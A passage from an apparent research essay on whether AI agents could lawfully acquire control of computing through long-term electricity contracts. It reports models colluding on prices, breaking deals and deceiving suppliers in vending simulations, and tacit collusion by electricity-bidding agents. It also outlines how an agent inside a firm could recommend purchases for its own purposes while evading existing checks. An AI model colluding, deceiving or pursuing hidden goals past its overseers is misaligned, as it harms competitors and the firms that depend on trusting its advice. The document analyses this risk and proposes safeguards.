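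TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act but later moved toward similar arrangements anyway. The models' agreements didn't last. In Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

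Breaking the rules didn't reliably lead to better results. Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in its head-to-head games, and it finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. By September, three newer models didn't collude, but all deceived their suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). An agent that stayed entirely within the law would have behaved differently from most of the models in these tests.

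### Agents in simulated electricity markets

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, also tested agents that sell electricity. They simulated a small grid with four generators, each run by an agent that learned by trial and error what price to ask. The agents couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. Each saw only its own sales, its own profit and the prices across the grid.

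The researchers tested 18 cases, varying demand, the differences in the generators' costs and whether the lines had limits. Agents generally charged only modestly more than competitive prices when the lines had no limits, and considerably more when they did. Bidding high is a way of withholding supply, because the grid operator buys from a plant only when it can't get the power more cheaply elsewhere.

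High prices alone don't prove collusion, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran three tests on the three most suspicious cases:

- They forced one agent to maximize its immediate profit and watched whether the others punished it by cutting their prices, then forgave it.
- They removed most of the agents' memory and their concern for future profits, to see whether the cooperation broke down.
- They let each agent in turn grab whatever profit it could, and checked whether this eventually left the agents worse off.

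Two cases were consistent with tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high without agreeing to. In the third, the grid's limited lines alone could explain the high prices. In the first two, agents without memory stopped punishing each other but still bid high, so part of their advantage came from their position on the grid.

This result is some of the best support for the argument that an agent could gain control lawfully. US law forbids companies to agree on prices, but it generally lets them watch each other and independently charge more. Agents could therefore raise the price of electricity without lying, stealing, using force or even making an agreement. In PJM, they would still face the market monitor and the limits on owners' offers.

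Language models may need less practice than the agents in that study. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, simulated local markets where participants trade power with each other. They compared a language model with random bidding and with a simple program that learns which prices work. The language model traded more from the start and kept its advantage when they changed the market.

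*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes simulated metals markets in which language models acted as five buyers and five sellers over 30 rounds. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to each other.

None of these simulations tested the purchase of a 15-year contract. The electricity agents sold power repeatedly in the same market. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran each case for 100,000 rounds, which would take more than 11 years in an hourly market, and kept demand and costs fixed. They call their findings an alarm bell rather than a conclusion. A buyer of nuclear output may sign only a few contracts in a decade, with sellers who check its credit and can refuse the deal.

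Success in simulation also doesn't carry over reliably to real business. GPT-6 Astra made the most money in the vending simulation, but its successor didn't make a single sale in Andon Labs' real-world test. Agents may also behave worse in simulation than they would with real customers. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer, reasoning that customers were "part of the simulation anyway." In the business tests, people gave the agents the goal of making money, so the tests can show how an agent pursues that goal, but not whether it would seek control of computing for reasons of its own.

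### Two routes to the same contracts

An agent could own the contracts through a company, as Bayern describes, or it could work for a firm that already has credit and sites. The practical obstacles are very different:

| | Company run by the agent | Agent working for an established firm |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Sellers and courts must accept an unusual company | The firm's executives sign |
| Credit | Large deposits, guarantors or investors | The firm's own credit rating |
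| Grid connection | Starts from nothing | The firm may already have connected sites |
| Laws on AI in companies | A ban like Ohio's could apply | Advice would probably remain legal |
| Approval of purchases | Whatever lenders and investors require | Managers, the board and auditors |
| Control of the computers | The agent, as far as its lenders allow | The firm, unless it lets the agent decide who uses them |

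The second route avoids nearly all the obstacles that stop the first. A hyperscaler's energy buyers already want long contracts, and an agent that recommended another 300 MW at $70 per MWh would add only about $184 million a year to the company's costs. The agent could give true reasons, such as growing demand and long waits for a connection. It might also recommend exclusive supply or the right to take over a plant if the seller fails, both of which are already in the Utah contract. Each recommendation could look prudent because it often would be prudent for the firm.

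The firm's existing checks could miss this. A purchasing department looks for overpayment and conflicts of interest, an auditor for false accounts, and a competition lawyer for promises to turn rivals away. An agent that recommended sound purchases for its own reasons would pass all three. A manager would be more likely to notice the problem by comparing the megawatts under contract with the megawatts needed by the computers the firm planned to install.

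But the electricity would belong to the firm. The agent would gain control of computing only if it also decided who used the machines, and the firm could take that authority away in a day, however long the power contracts lasted. A firm can therefore limit the risk by keeping decisions about buying power separate from decisions about who gets computing time, and by having people make at least one of these two kinds of decision.

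For now, firms also have an ordinary reason to check an agent's work, because it may not be good enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. The protection that this checking provides will probably weaken as agents improve. The best scores on Vending-Bench 2 have been rising by about $822 a month, and firms that find fewer mistakes will presumably check less.

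### The case for each side

Those who take the argument seriously can point out that no single agent would have to acquire everything. Several hyperscalers might use copies of the same model to plan their electricity purchases. If every copy favored long, exclusive contracts, the companies' 27% share of PJM's merchant nuclear capacity could grow quickly, even if none of them meant to shut others out. The experiments with electricity sellers show that agents can coordinate without communicating.

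But those agents had thousands of rounds to learn to punish each other, while the copies would make only a few deals a year. The hyperscalers would also still compete for customers. For their purchases to give the copies control, each copy would have to put a goal it shared with the others ahead of its employer's goals and influence who could use the computers.

Skeptics can answer that the lawful route requires the consent of a generator, a lender, a grid operator and a local council at different stages. Any of them can refuse for an ordinary reason such as poor credit, without suspecting anything about the agent. The process also takes years, which gives people time to notice. Even with a contract in place, officials can disconnect most data centers in an emergency or help rivals get power elsewhere. This objection is very strong against an agent acting through its own company, but weaker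 against one inside a hyperscaler, because the people whose consent it needs are used to giving it.

A rule against lying would also restrain an agent more than the argument assumes. Lenders ask who controls a company, and a manager can ask an agent why it wants another 1,000 MW and whether it has any purpose besides the firm's. Thorstad notes that telling people its plans would hardly help a system that wanted to disempower them. An agent that couldn't lie would have to reveal its purpose or refuse to answer, and a refusal should be enough to stop the purchase. The rule works only if someone asks, and managers who are pleased with the firm's new power contracts may not think to ask.
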